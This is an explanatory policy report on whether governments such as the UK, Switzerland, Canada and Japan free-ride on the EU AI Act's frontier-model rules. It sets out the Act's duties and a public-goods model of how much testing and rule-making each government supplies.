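# Regulatory free-riding between neighbouring jurisdictions on frontier AI safety

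## Frontier AI rules and the governments that stand outside them

Regulatory free-riding occurs when a government does less rule-making or testing than it otherwise would because it expects another government's work to protect its people, and it contributes nothing to that work. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, that work is mainly the European Union's. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, binds the small group of firms that build these models. The same firms sell their models in the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Japan, whose governments may think the EU has already done the work. In this report, a neighbour is a jurisdiction whose rules a government can expect to reach the same firms, whether or not the two share a border, so the EU is a neighbour to all four countries.

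### Few suppliers, many governments

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers (its weights) that the developer sets by training it on text, code and images. Such models are called "general-purpose" because one model can draft a contract, write software and answer a question about a drug. Developers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The largest training runs occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and the developer pays for them before it can sell the model. Serving one more country afterwards costs comparatively little. Industries with such costs tend to have a few sellers serving a world market, and the European Commission describes models at this level as the work of "a handful of companies". The best known are American (OpenAI,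 Anthropic, Google), followed by Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Most governments therefore face firms whose offices, engineers and data centres are in another jurisdiction. They cannot easily inspect the premises or question the staff. They can set conditions on selling to their residents, but a firm that refuses those conditions loses less in a small market such as Switzerland, with about nine million people, than in the EU, with about 450 million.

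The governments of frontier developers' home countries have more tools available. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States has no federal statute on frontier models but a good deal of federal activity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. On 12 June 2026 the federal government also issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not U.S. citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. California and New York have passed laws that make developers publish safety frameworks, and Illinois has approved one that also requires outside evaluation. CSIS judged that the EU regime covers a broader range of models, risks and harms than any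 of these state laws. For that reason, most discussion of relying on another jurisdiction's rules concerns the EU, though a British or Canadian minister could in principle rely on California's too.

### What developers owe under the AI Act

The Act has two tiers of duties for models, with the safety duties in the upper tier. The lower tier consists mostly of disclosure duties and covers every general-purpose model that a "provider" puts on the EU market. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a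 summary of the training content.

That tier is for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, includes any model with "high impact capabilities", which are presumed once cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower tier's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. *Article 52*, in the same edition, requires a provider whose model meets the condition, or will meet it, to notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue in the notification that the model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold. Open-source release reduces a provider's duties in the lower tier but gives no exemption in this one.

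Providers in the upper tier have four further duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level", whether these stem from the model's development, its sale or its use.
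- They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models.
- They must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against attack.

The phrase "at Union level" matters to people outside the EU because the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market, through a model's reach or through harm to things like public health, security and fundamental rights. A provider therefore has no duty under the Act to assess the risks to Korea. Koreans may well benefit if the developer makes the model safer and releases the same version everywhere, but that benefit would be incidental.

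### Developers based outside the EU

These duties also apply to developers in California who sell into the EU, because *Article 2*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. According to the site's summary, the representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and cooperates with the AI Office. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office.

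Whether the EU's rules apply to a model depends on whether it has been "placed on the market", a phrase the European Commission reads broadly. The Commission counts offering a model for download, giving access through a cloud service or an API (an interface through which other software calls the model), and building the model into an app. Even a model that a firm uses only internally can count, if the process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the phrase authoritatively.

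*EU releases final version of AI Code of Practice* (2025), a briefing by the British trade association techUK, describes a wider test, under which the law reaches providers anywhere if people in the EU use the output. That test applies to AI *systems*, the finished products built on models, and not to the models themselves. If a developer launches a model in Britain and keeps it off the EU market altogether, the model duties do not apply to it, so a British government could not rely on them.

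Firms that adapt someone else's model mostly avoid the provider's duties. On the Commission's reading, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A Zurich start-up that tunes an American model for German customers is unlikely to approach that threshold, so the duties stay with the original developer.

### The Code of Practice

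The four duties are too brief for a developer to know how to comply with them. The detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by experts the Commission appointed and published by the Commission on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security, which contains ten commitments, covers only those with systemic risk.

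artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out the procedure. A developer that signs first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which it must confirm within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. The framework sorts risk into measurable tiers, at least one of them beyond anything the developer's models have reached, and estimates when a model will pass the current highest tier. For each model the developer then identifies the risks, writes scenarios for how harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with its tiers, leaving a safety margin for abilities that testing may have missed. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead until it has brought the risk down. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model before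 release.

Once a model is on sale, signatories must give independent outside evaluators free access to its most advanced versions, including variants with few safety restrictions, unless a similarly safe model is already available. CSIS notes that the Act itself does not require third-party evaluation, so the Code adds a substantive requirement here. Signatories must also report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on severity and are as short as two days for harm to critical infrastructure.

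Developers give the EU's AI Office their unredacted safety framework and full model report, but they publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to reduce risk. The AI Act's confidentiality rules also cover the information developers supply. A Canadian regulator would have to work from the summary unless the developer sent more or Canada had an arrangement with the EU for exchanging confidential material.

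A developer may refuse to sign the EU's code of practice, but it must then show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have bound developers since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and documents. In the European Commission's edition, *Article 92* lets it require access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. *Article 93* lets it tell a provider to reduce a risk, to restrict sales, or to withdraw or recall the model. *Article 101* sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any firm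 with turnover above €500 million.

The AI Office's powers come with conditions. It must consult a board of member-state representatives before evaluating a model, and may evaluate one only if the developer's documents have not settled whether the developer complies, or to investigate systemic risk "at Union level". It can instruct a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about risk at that level. The AI Office also says it prefers to start with technical dialogue with developers and to use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

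The EU AI Office may not have enough staff for those cases. A report by the group Pour Demain, discussed in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The EU delayed part of its AI law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring, or safety components in goods such as medical devices. The legislators' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

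The Omnibus did not change the dates on which the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply. It amends two points of the article that sets the Act's timetable, but not the point that covers those models. The law firm Steptoe also concludes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the regulation does not suspend or defer these duties.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
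| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Omnibus did affect frontier developers in two smaller ways. First, the Commission now publishes its own assessment of whether a code of practice is adequate, and can no longer approve one through a formal legal act. The legislators added that following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Second, the AI Office became the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, so one office now oversees both a developer's chatbot and the model underneath it.

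### Rules and evaluation capacity

A government that wants safer frontier models can supply binding rules, which are duties backed by penalties, and evaluation capacity, which is the staff, computing power, methods and model access it needs to test the models itself. A regulator that has rules but cannot test models depends on what firms report about themselves. If it can test models but has no binding rules, it relies on firms to grant access and cannot stop a release when it finds a problem. The US federal government has mostly built evaluation capacity, while the EU legislated first and is still building its ability to test. Because a government can fund one and rely on a neighbour for the other, any judgment about whether it is free-riding has to assess the two separately.

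The six governments that matter most here have made different choices:

- The United Kingdom has a large public testing body, the AI Security Institute, and no statute on frontier models.
- Switzerland has chosen to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and adapt its existing laws, without copying the AI Act.
- Canada lost its main AI bill when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, but has an AI safety institute.
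- Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that relies on cooperation and carries no penalties, and also has a safety institute.
- South Korea has had a binding AI Basic Act since January 2026, with safety duties for the largest models.
- Singapore works through voluntary frameworks and testing tools.

Having few rules on frontier AI is weak evidence that a government is free-riding. It may hold back because it hopes to attract AI firms, doubts the danger, or knows that its small market gives it little leverage over a company in San Francisco. The questions are whether these governments do less because the EU does more, and whether the protection they would be relying on reaches their people.

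## What counts as free-riding and what only looks like it

A government with no frontier AI law may have dropped its bill when the EU passed the AI Act, or it may never have wanted one. It may be free-riding only in the first case, and establishing that requires knowing what it would have done if the EU had not regulated frontier models.

### Four conditions

According to *The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members of a group have a reason to leave the work to others when each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, when a member loses more by contributing than it gains from its own contribution, and when its choice hardly affects what the others do. Switzerland's position beside the EU comes close to meeting these conditions. If the AI Act already makes OpenAI test its models, a similar Swiss law may add little safety and would still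 cost money to enforce, and the EU is unlikely to change the Act because of anything Switzerland does.

A reason to free-ride is not yet free-riding, though. A government is free-riding on another government's rules or testing only if all of these hold:

1. The other government's work protects its people, or it expects that work to protect them.
2. It makes less effort of its own than it would have made without the other government's work.
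3. The protection is the reason for the lower effort.
4. It contributes nothing to the work in return.

An expectation, even a mistaken one, is enough to meet the first condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says of free-riding in general that people only have to think they can get the good without contributing. If Canadian ministers cancelled a testing programme because they wrongly believed that the AI Act makes developers assess risks to Canadians, they would be free-riding, and Canadians would have less protection than the ministers supposed.

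The second and third conditions are not always met together. A government might decide that the EU's AI Act is heavy-handed and abandon its own bill in reaction. It would have done more if the EU had done nothing, but it is not counting on the EU to protect anyone.

The last condition leaves room for several kinds of contribution. A government can contribute resources by paying for tests, sharing the results or lending engineers. It can also accept constraints by imposing binding rules on developers in its territory. A country with no law on frontier models still contributes if its testing body sends useful findings to the AI Office. There is no exact threshold for how much a government must contribute before it stops counting as a free-rider.

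These conditions are stricter than ordinary usage, in which anyone who enjoys a good without helping to produce it is a free rider. By that standard, almost every country whose residents use a model made safer for the EU market would be a free rider, including countries that would never have written a rule. The encyclopedia entry *Free Rider* reports a similar objection to the economist Mancur Olson, who wrote the first book-length study of the problem, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Critics said he stretched the concept too far by counting as free riders people who sympathised with a cause but did not join. Someone may care about the environment and still dislike an environmental group's strategy, or doubt that the group achieves anything. A government may likewise worry about frontier AI and think the AI Act a poor way to deal with it.

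### Other reasons for having no law

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold set out a simple game in which a government decides whether to regulate a technology, firms comply, evade or leave, and the government responds. One possible outcome is no regulation, either because the government thinks the technology is harmless or because it thinks policing evasion would cost more than it is worth. Neither reason depends on protection from another jurisdiction's rules.

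A government that is waiting to learn differs from one that sincerely thinks the risk is small, because it accepts that the danger may be serious but does not know which rule would help. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Rishi Sunak argued against acting too early in 2023, when he was British prime minister. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, he said the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and asked how the government could legislate for something it did not yet fully understand. Waiting can become free-riding, because a government takes less risk by waiting if another jurisdiction's rules protect its people in the meantime.

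Other governments want to regulate but cannot bind a firm based abroad, or fear that the firm would withhold its models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that firms may leave Britain rather than comply, and concludes that a Brussels effect is more likely than a London one.

However, the paper applies that worry only to requirements that companies "do not already comply with". A developer that already meets the EU's duties would lose little by meeting identical ones in Britain, apart from the cost of dealing with a second regulator. Fear of losing access is therefore a good explanation for not adopting stricter or unusual rules, but a weaker one for refusing to copy the EU's.

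Regulatory competition, in which governments adjust their rules to attract firms or investment, is probably the easiest explanation to confuse with free-riding. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which offered technology companies low taxes and light regulation, had more reason to please them once they had settled there, and left other EU countries with part of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. In AI, industry representatives warn that founders and firms will leave for the United States or Dubai. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the belief behind such warnings, that a country must give up safety rules to keep pace, and points out that China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023. Even if that belief is mistaken, it can still be the reason a minister does not introduce a law.

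The two kinds of behaviour respond differently to what other governments do. Bengio and colleagues observe that countries may hesitate over safety measures particularly when they think other countries are not adopting comparable ones. A government in that position does less because it expects others to do little, whereas a free-riding government does less because it expects others to do a lot. If the EU tightened its rules, the competing government could usually afford to tighten its own, and the free-riding one would relax. (A government that hopes to poach firms fleeing the EU is an exception, since it too might relax.)

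Firms can relocate an activity to avoid a rule without any government free-riding. Lancieri and colleagues describe how Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law has a broad fair-use defence, and then offered the search service to Europeans. This approach is less useful to an AI developer, which can train a model anywhere but is subject to the AI Act once it places the model on the EU market.

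Two further practices openly use another government's work. Under formal reliance, one regulator takes account of another's assessment but makes its own decision. ICMRA's *Statement from Global Medicines Regulators on the Value of Regulatory Reliance* quotes the World Health Organization's definition, under which the relying authority "remains independent, responsible and accountable" for what it decides. A government that copies the EU's requirements into its own law (the de jure Brussels effect) avoids the work of drafting them but must still pay to supervise firms. If it never enforces the copied law, it avoids most of the effort, and whether that counts as free-riding again depends on the reason.

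### Five invented countries

Imagine five countries of about ten million people each. Their residents use the same American models, and none of the five has a law on frontier AI.

| Country | Why it has no law | What it would do if the EU repealed its rules | Free-riding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvenia | The cabinet dropped a finished bill and a testing budget after officials advised that the AI Act would make the same firms safer | Revive both | Yes |
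| Belmark | Ministers think current models pose little danger | Nothing new | No |
| Corland | A developer warned that it would withhold its models | Nothing new, since it would now be acting alone | No |
| Drovia | The government wants AI firms to open research offices there | Nothing new, or loosen other rules to keep up | No |
| Estmere | Its regulator uses the AI Office's assessments under a published agreement, sends engineers to joint tests, and decides for itself which models public bodies may use | Pay for its own assessments | No |

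Estmere is the hardest to classify. Like Arvenia, it does less than it would alone, and does so because of the EU, but it contributes engineers. If it called them home and contributed nothing else, it would meet all four conditions, even with the published agreement. An arrangement can be both formal reliance and free-riding, because formal reliance determines who answers for a decision, while free-riding depends on who does the work and who pays.

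Real governments also have more mixed motives than these examples suggest. Drovia's finance ministry might want the research offices, while its health ministry worried about the models but was reassured by the AI Act. Free-riding is then best judged by how much effort Drovia would restore if the EU's protection disappeared. Suppose Drovia would have spent €20 million a year on testing without the AI Act and now spends €5 million. If the hope of attracting firms accounts for €10 million of the cut, the EU's protection accounts for at most the remaining €5 million.

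### Disagreement about which rules to have

Governments may also fail to act together because they want different rules, a possibility that was central to a dispute about AI ethics standards. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) reports that von Ingersleben-Seip (2023) gave two explanations for why countries had adopted common technical standards for AI but not common ethical ones. The first was that countries' values differ widely. The second was that ethical standards are public goods, meaning that nobody can easily stop a country from using a standard and that its use leaves no less for the rest. If the second explanation is right, each country has a reason to let others do the work.

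Bova and colleagues accept the first explanation but doubt the second. They think her data show countries seeking different ethical standards, not free-riding on one another's efforts to produce them. They raise this objection in a footnote in a paper mainly about private AI regulators, and do not reanalyse her evidence.

The objection is persuasive. Technical standards are public goods in much the same way, since any country can follow one after publication, yet countries managed to adopt them. So being public goods cannot by itself explain why ethical standards failed. Also, a free rider wants the thing it doesn't help produce, so a country that was leaving the drafting to others should be happy to adopt the finished text. If it rejects the text or writes a rival one, it probably wanted something else.

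Game theorists call such a conflict a "battle of the sexes", in which everyone would rather agree than not, but each side prefers a different agreement. Cullity (2025), in *Notes to The Free Rider Problem*, distinguishes it from a mere coordination problem, which better information could solve, because the parties' interests conflict. Sharing the costs would not solve it either. If Japan prefers voluntary cooperation with developers to binding duties, an EU offer to pay half of Japan's enforcement costs does not address its objection.

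### The argument in four premises

The case that free-riding weakens frontier AI safety depends on four claims:

1. The neighbour's rules protect people outside its territory.
2. Governments outside expect that protection.
3. Because of it, they do less than they otherwise would.
4. As a result, governments taken together do too little.

One jurisdiction's rules certainly do protect outsiders in some fields. *The International Antitrust Paradox* (2026) finds this in the review of large cross-border mergers. Such a merger effectively needs clearance from every major authority, so the strictest one determines the outcome worldwide. AI models are different because a developer can offer different versions or safeguards in different places, whereas two companies cannot easily merge in Canada while staying separate in Europe. Whether the EU's rules protect people elsewhere therefore depends on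 what developers choose to offer there.

If the protection turned out to be weak, the argument would still hold in a modified form. Governments that had cut back because they expected to be protected would have made a mistake, and their people would be worse off than if the free-riding had worked.

The examples above cast doubt on whether governments that expect protection from elsewhere do less as a result. A government can expect the EU to protect its people without cutting back its own plans, because it had none. The EU's work may even lead that government to do more. Once the EU has worked out how to define a systemic-risk model and developers have set up procedures to comply, a similar law is easier for a neighbour to write and for firms to obey.

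Whether a government does "too little" is usually judged against what governments would choose if they decided together and shared the cost. By that standard, some free-riding is harmless. Once a competent laboratory has tested whether a model helps with biological weapons and shared its results, twenty more laboratories running the same test may add almost nothing. Relying on others does harm when the one laboratory is overstretched, or when nobody tests for a danger because every government assumes another will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would call that last case a free rider problem without free-riding, because no government has produced anything for the others to use.

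### Five tests for real countries

Outsiders cannot observe what Britain or Japan would have done without the AI Act, but five kinds of evidence can help them judge: the reasons a government gave, the timing of its decisions, whether it does least where the Act's spillover is strongest, the size of the country, and what the government did instead of legislating.

Governments' stated reasons are the easiest evidence to collect and to misread. Few ministers will say publicly that they are relying on the EU to keep their citizens safe, so silence about the EU is only weak evidence against free-riding. Calling a policy "pro-innovation" is compatible with nearly every motive discussed above. An impact assessment or cabinet paper would be strong evidence of free-riding if it cited the AI Act as a reason to do less, but not if it mentioned the Act only as something to align with.

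A free-riding government should scale back its plans when foreign protection becomes likely. The European Parliament added general-purpose AI to its version of the AI Act in June 2023, negotiators then agreed on a category for models with systemic risk, and the Act came into force in August 2024. A government that had already refused to legislate in early 2023 is unlikely to have been reacting to these duties, because they did not yet exist. A bill dropped in 2025 fits free-riding better, but the government may instead have been responding to Donald Trump's return to the White House that January, since his administration might treat foreign rules for American models as overreach. A retreat by the EU would be a clearer test, because a free-riding government should then do more. The Digital Omnibus left the duties on frontier models in place, so it does not provide that test for them.

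The test of spillover strength comes from environmental economics. *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001) used United Nations monitoring data to compare pollution in rivers that cross borders with pollution in rivers that stay within one country. If countries free-ride, the international rivers should be dirtier, because part of the damage falls on other countries. The results suggested that free-riding may raise pollution substantially, but the estimates depended on whether the analysis adjusted for lasting differences between countries ("country effects"). Without such adjustments, a poor or badly governed country can look like a free rider.

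Only a handful of governments matter for frontier AI, too few for statistics of that kind, but one can still compare policies within a country. The EU's rules should protect outsiders best against dangers that developers reduce in the model itself, such as the model helping with a cyberattack. They should do less about local matters, such as how a Korean hospital uses a chatbot. A free-riding government would therefore neglect dangers in the model and address local ones. But a government that can control its own hospitals and has no hold over a firm in San Francisco would do the same, so this pattern alone doesn't show free-riding.

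Country size is ambiguous in the same way. A small country has more reason to free-ride, because its own contribution changes little, but it also has less power over developers and more to fear from losing access to their models. A country needs leverage to impose duties on Google, but it needs much less to support evaluation capacity by helping pay for another government's testing programme or seconding staff to it. If a small, rich country says it takes the danger seriously but offers neither rules nor money, its weakness explains the lack of rules but not the lack of money.

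What a government did instead is probably the most informative evidence, since acting takes more effort than making a speech. A large public testing body is evidence against free-riding on evaluation, and it is also a contribution if its findings reach other governments. Tax breaks and fast planning permission for data centres suggest competition for investment. A rival set of rules suggests disagreement with the EU about what to require. The pattern that best fits free-riding is ministers cancelling a programme that officials had planned and costed, after the EU had acted, and putting nothing in its place.

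## The economics of relying on a neighbour's rules

Economists have a standard explanation for why a government might cut a programme after another government acts. It also helps predict when the cut will be large, when it will do little harm, and when the government will do more instead.

### Public goods and who pays for them

The modern theory of public goods begins with Paul Samuelson's *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). A lower risk of an engineered pandemic is a public good. A Swiss resident can benefit from it without reducing the benefit to a German, and a government that reduces the risk for Germans can hardly avoid reducing it for the Swiss.

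Samuelson's rule for a public good is to keep producing it until everyone's combined benefit from one more unit falls to the cost of that unit, whereas the buyer of an ordinary good compares the price with their own benefit alone. Suppose an extra safety test costs €1 million and is worth €600,000 to the EU and €100,000 to each of five neighbours. The test is worth €1.1 million to the six together, so collectively they should want it, but none of them gains enough to pay for it alone. They could split the bill according to benefit, but then each would have a reason to understate its benefit, as Samuelson recognised.

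Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* explains why some groups still provide public goods. In a large group of small members, nobody gains enough to act. But in what Olson called a "privileged" group, one member gains so much that it would pay the whole cost itself, so the group gets the good. The Oxford-led report *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that powerful states could fill this role in AI safety by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. The EU fits this description because it had enough reason to impose binding rules on developers regardless of what Switzerland did.

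### A model of two governments

Take two governments that each choose how much effort to put into rules and testing. Each one's net gain is

*b × ln(x + s × y) − x*

where *x* is its own effort, *y* is the other government's effort, and *s* is the spillover, the share of the other's protection that reaches its people. The number *b* measures how much the government values protection, so it is higher for a government with more people or more worried ones. The natural logarithm, *ln*, makes each extra unit of protection worth less than the one before. Each unit of effort costs 1.

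One more unit of effort adds *b / (x + s × y)* to the government's benefit. The government keeps adding effort until this gain falls to 1, the cost of a unit. Its optimal level of effort is therefore *b − s × y*, or zero if that is negative.

Let the large bloc have *b* = 10 and its small neighbour *b* = 2. (All the numbers are invented, but it may help to think of a unit as €10 million a year.) When both governments have adjusted to each other, the results are:

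| Spillover *s* | Bloc's effort | Neighbour's effort | Protection of the neighbour's people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The neighbour stops providing any protection of its own once a fifth of the bloc's protection reaches it, an effect economists call crowding out. The threshold is a fifth because the neighbour's *b* is a fifth of the bloc's, so smaller countries stop at lower levels of spillover. If *b* were proportional to population, Japan would stop at a spillover of about 27%, the UK at 15%, Canada at 9% and Switzerland at 2%.

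The last column is less obvious. Between *s* = 0 and *s* = 0.2, the neighbour's people become no safer, because their government withdraws one unit of its own protection for every unit the bloc provides. Only its taxpayers gain. Foreign rules make the neighbour's people safer only once their government has no protection of its own left to withdraw.

This assumes that the neighbour knows *s*. If it believes *s* is 0.2 when the true figure is 0.05, it still does nothing, and its people get 0.5 units of protection instead of the 2 they would have had without the bloc.

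### How much is lost

At *s* = 1, both governments' people benefit from all 10 units of protection the bloc produces. Samuelson's rule gives a joint optimum of 12 units, because the two governments together value protection at 10 + 2. The last two units are worth little more than they cost, so stopping at 10 loses the pair about 0.19 units of net benefit, or €1.9 million against the bloc's spending of €100 million. Complete free-riding by one small country may therefore cost very little.

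With ten such neighbours, the bloc still supplies 10, since it considers only its own people, and the neighbours still supply nothing. But the joint optimum is now 30, and the loss is about 13 units, more than the bloc's budget. Varian finds the same pattern in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, where identical contributors maintain a computer system. As their number grows, their total effort stays constant while the optimal amount rises.

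In the model, maximising the combined gain takes a total of 12 units of effort at every value of *s*. From *s* = 0.2 upwards, the bloc can do all 12, because its effort protects its own large population as well as some of the neighbour's. The inefficiency arises because the bloc ignores people outside it and stops at 10. The AI Act's focus on risks "at Union level" is a real example of a bloc setting rules for its own people. A neighbour that wanted to help might therefore do more good by funding extra work in the bloc than by starting its own.

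That conclusion depends on both governments having the same costs. Varian shows that when the result depends on the governments' total effort, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, even if another could do it more cheaply. A small country with excellent testers might not use them because a larger neighbour, with more at stake, was already testing at greater expense.

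The order of moves also matters, because in Varian's analysis the first mover can sometimes do nothing and leave the work to the other. The bloc would not do this if its neighbour's *b* were 2, because the neighbour would supply too little to satisfy it. At *s* = 1, doing nothing is worthwhile only if the neighbour's *b* is above about 3.7 and the bloc can convince the neighbour that the bloc will never step in. Measured by population, even Japan falls below that threshold, so in this model it is unsurprising that the EU went first.

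Giving a neighbour money may not increase total spending on safety. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, proved that a small redistribution of wealth among people who already contribute to a public good leaves the total supply unchanged. Suppose the EU and Canada both fund one testing programme, and the EU gives Canada €1 million to spend as it likes. Canada can then contribute €1 million more and the EU €1 million less, which leaves the programme's budget and both governments' other spending unchanged. The result holds only if both contribute and their contributions are interchangeable, so it does not cover a government that pays nothing or one whose work mainly protects its own people. It also does not cover a grant that pays part of the cost of each extra test, because such a grant makes testing cheaper for the recipient.

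The model leaves out much that matters to real governments. For instance, it allows effort to fall gradually, whereas a government either passes a law or doesn't. And when two governments both do nothing, the model can't show whether one is free-riding and the other sees little danger.

### When a neighbour's rules make one's own cheaper

The EU's work gives its neighbour a reason to do less, but it can also lower the neighbour's costs, since any government may copy the EU's texts and developers can reuse the reports they wrote for the EU.

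If the neighbour pays *c* for each unit instead of 1, its best effort becomes *b / c − s × y*. Suppose copying texts and tests halves its cost. At *s* = 0.2, it then supplies about 2.1 units, where previously it supplied none. That is slightly more than the 2 units it would have supplied at the original cost with no bloc. Its people have 4 units of protection, twice as much as before.

The same neighbour can thus do nothing or more than it would alone, depending on how much of its cost the bloc's work removes. If its costs fell by a quarter, it would supply only 0.7 units, and they must fall by almost half before its effort returns to the level it would choose alone. A higher spillover requires a larger saving. Even if its costs halved, the neighbour would stop completely once *s* reached 0.4.

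The neighbour that supplies 2.1 units at half price spends about 1.04, roughly half of what it would have spent alone. An observer who looked only at its spending would see a large cut and suspect free-riding, even though the neighbour was producing more protection than before.

Copying a neighbour's rules probably saves less than half the cost of regulating, because drafting is a small part of the expense and the country must still pay for supervision. A published set of test questions saves real work, but a government still needs access to the model and staff who understand the results. The saving is likely to be largest for a country that already has a capable regulator and lacks only a law.

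### Efforts that do not simply add up

The model adds the home jurisdiction's contribution to whatever part of the bloc's crosses the border, so a unit of one can replace a unit of the other. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that economists had usually assumed a simple sum like this, but that other rules mattered in practice, such as counting only the largest contribution or only the smallest.

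The value of AI incident reports is close to a simple sum of what each country contributes. Each country that collects them adds cases the others have not seen, and a pattern may become visible only when there are enough cases. When contributions add up this way, each government has a reason to leave collection to others, as in the model at *s* = 1. Blomquist and colleagues give the joint development of safety assessment standards as their example of effort that adds up. That example seems less clear, because after a few competent teams have drafted a good standard, another twenty drafters may contribute little beyond their agreement to use it.

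A research breakthrough is a "best-shot" good, meaning that only the most successful effort counts. Blomquist and colleagues mention formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program has some property. If one laboratory finds a way to prove that a frontier model will never take a certain kind of action, a second laboratory that gets half as far adds nothing. Testing a model for a well-defined danger is partly a best-shot good too. If *b* is 10 for the bloc and 2 for its neighbour, the bloc does all the work, and nothing is lost because the neighbour does none. A problem arises when two governments both have *b* = 10, because either could do the whole job but each would prefer the other to do it, so both may wait.

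Protecting a model's weights against theft is a "weakest-link" good. If a developer keeps copies in data centres in several countries, a thief needs to steal only the worst-guarded one, and every country then faces the same stolen model. A government cannot free-ride here, because cutting its own effort lowers its own people's protection, but it may still do too little. With *b* at 10 for the bloc and 2 for the neighbour, the neighbour will not go above 2 units and the bloc gains nothing by exceeding that, although the joint optimum is 6 units from each.

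Going from 2 units to 6 would make the bloc about 7 units better off and the neighbour about 1.8 worse off. The bloc should therefore be willing to pay the neighbour to guard its data centres properly. Varian's analysis implies there would be no such shortfall if the two governments were identical and each trusted the other to do its part. Trust matters because a government that expects the other to do nothing should do nothing too.

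These distinctions affect how worried the EU should be about its neighbours. The EU loses nothing when a small country fails to add to a best-shot good, but the same country can undo the EU's safety work if it hosts a badly guarded copy of a frontier model.

In an early discussion of AI as a global public good, AI Impacts (2016) used a longer list of types of public good from Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*. It classed the technical work of making advanced AI safe as a best-shot good, like defence against asteroids, and expected at least one government to find the work worthwhile. It expected more difficulty with "mutual restraint", in which countries refrain from doing something, such as using a powerful AI system to benefit only themselves. Mutual restraint depends less on money than on agreement and enforcement. AI Impacts assumed that governments would build the most advanced systems.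 Companies now build them, but a race between companies creates a similar problem. If developers skip safety work to release first, a safety technique that one of them has published will not protect anyone.

### Evidence from military alliances

The best-known test of the theory concerns NATO. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) treated deterrence as a public good for the allies, because an army that deters an attack on West Germany also protects Belgium at almost no extra cost. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same costs but value defence differently. Once Big Atlantis has bought what it wants for itself, Little Atlantis already has more defence than it would have bought alone, so it buys none. This is the case *s* = 1 in the worked model. When they accounted for free protection making a country richer, the small ally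 contributed something, but still less than its share of the benefits.

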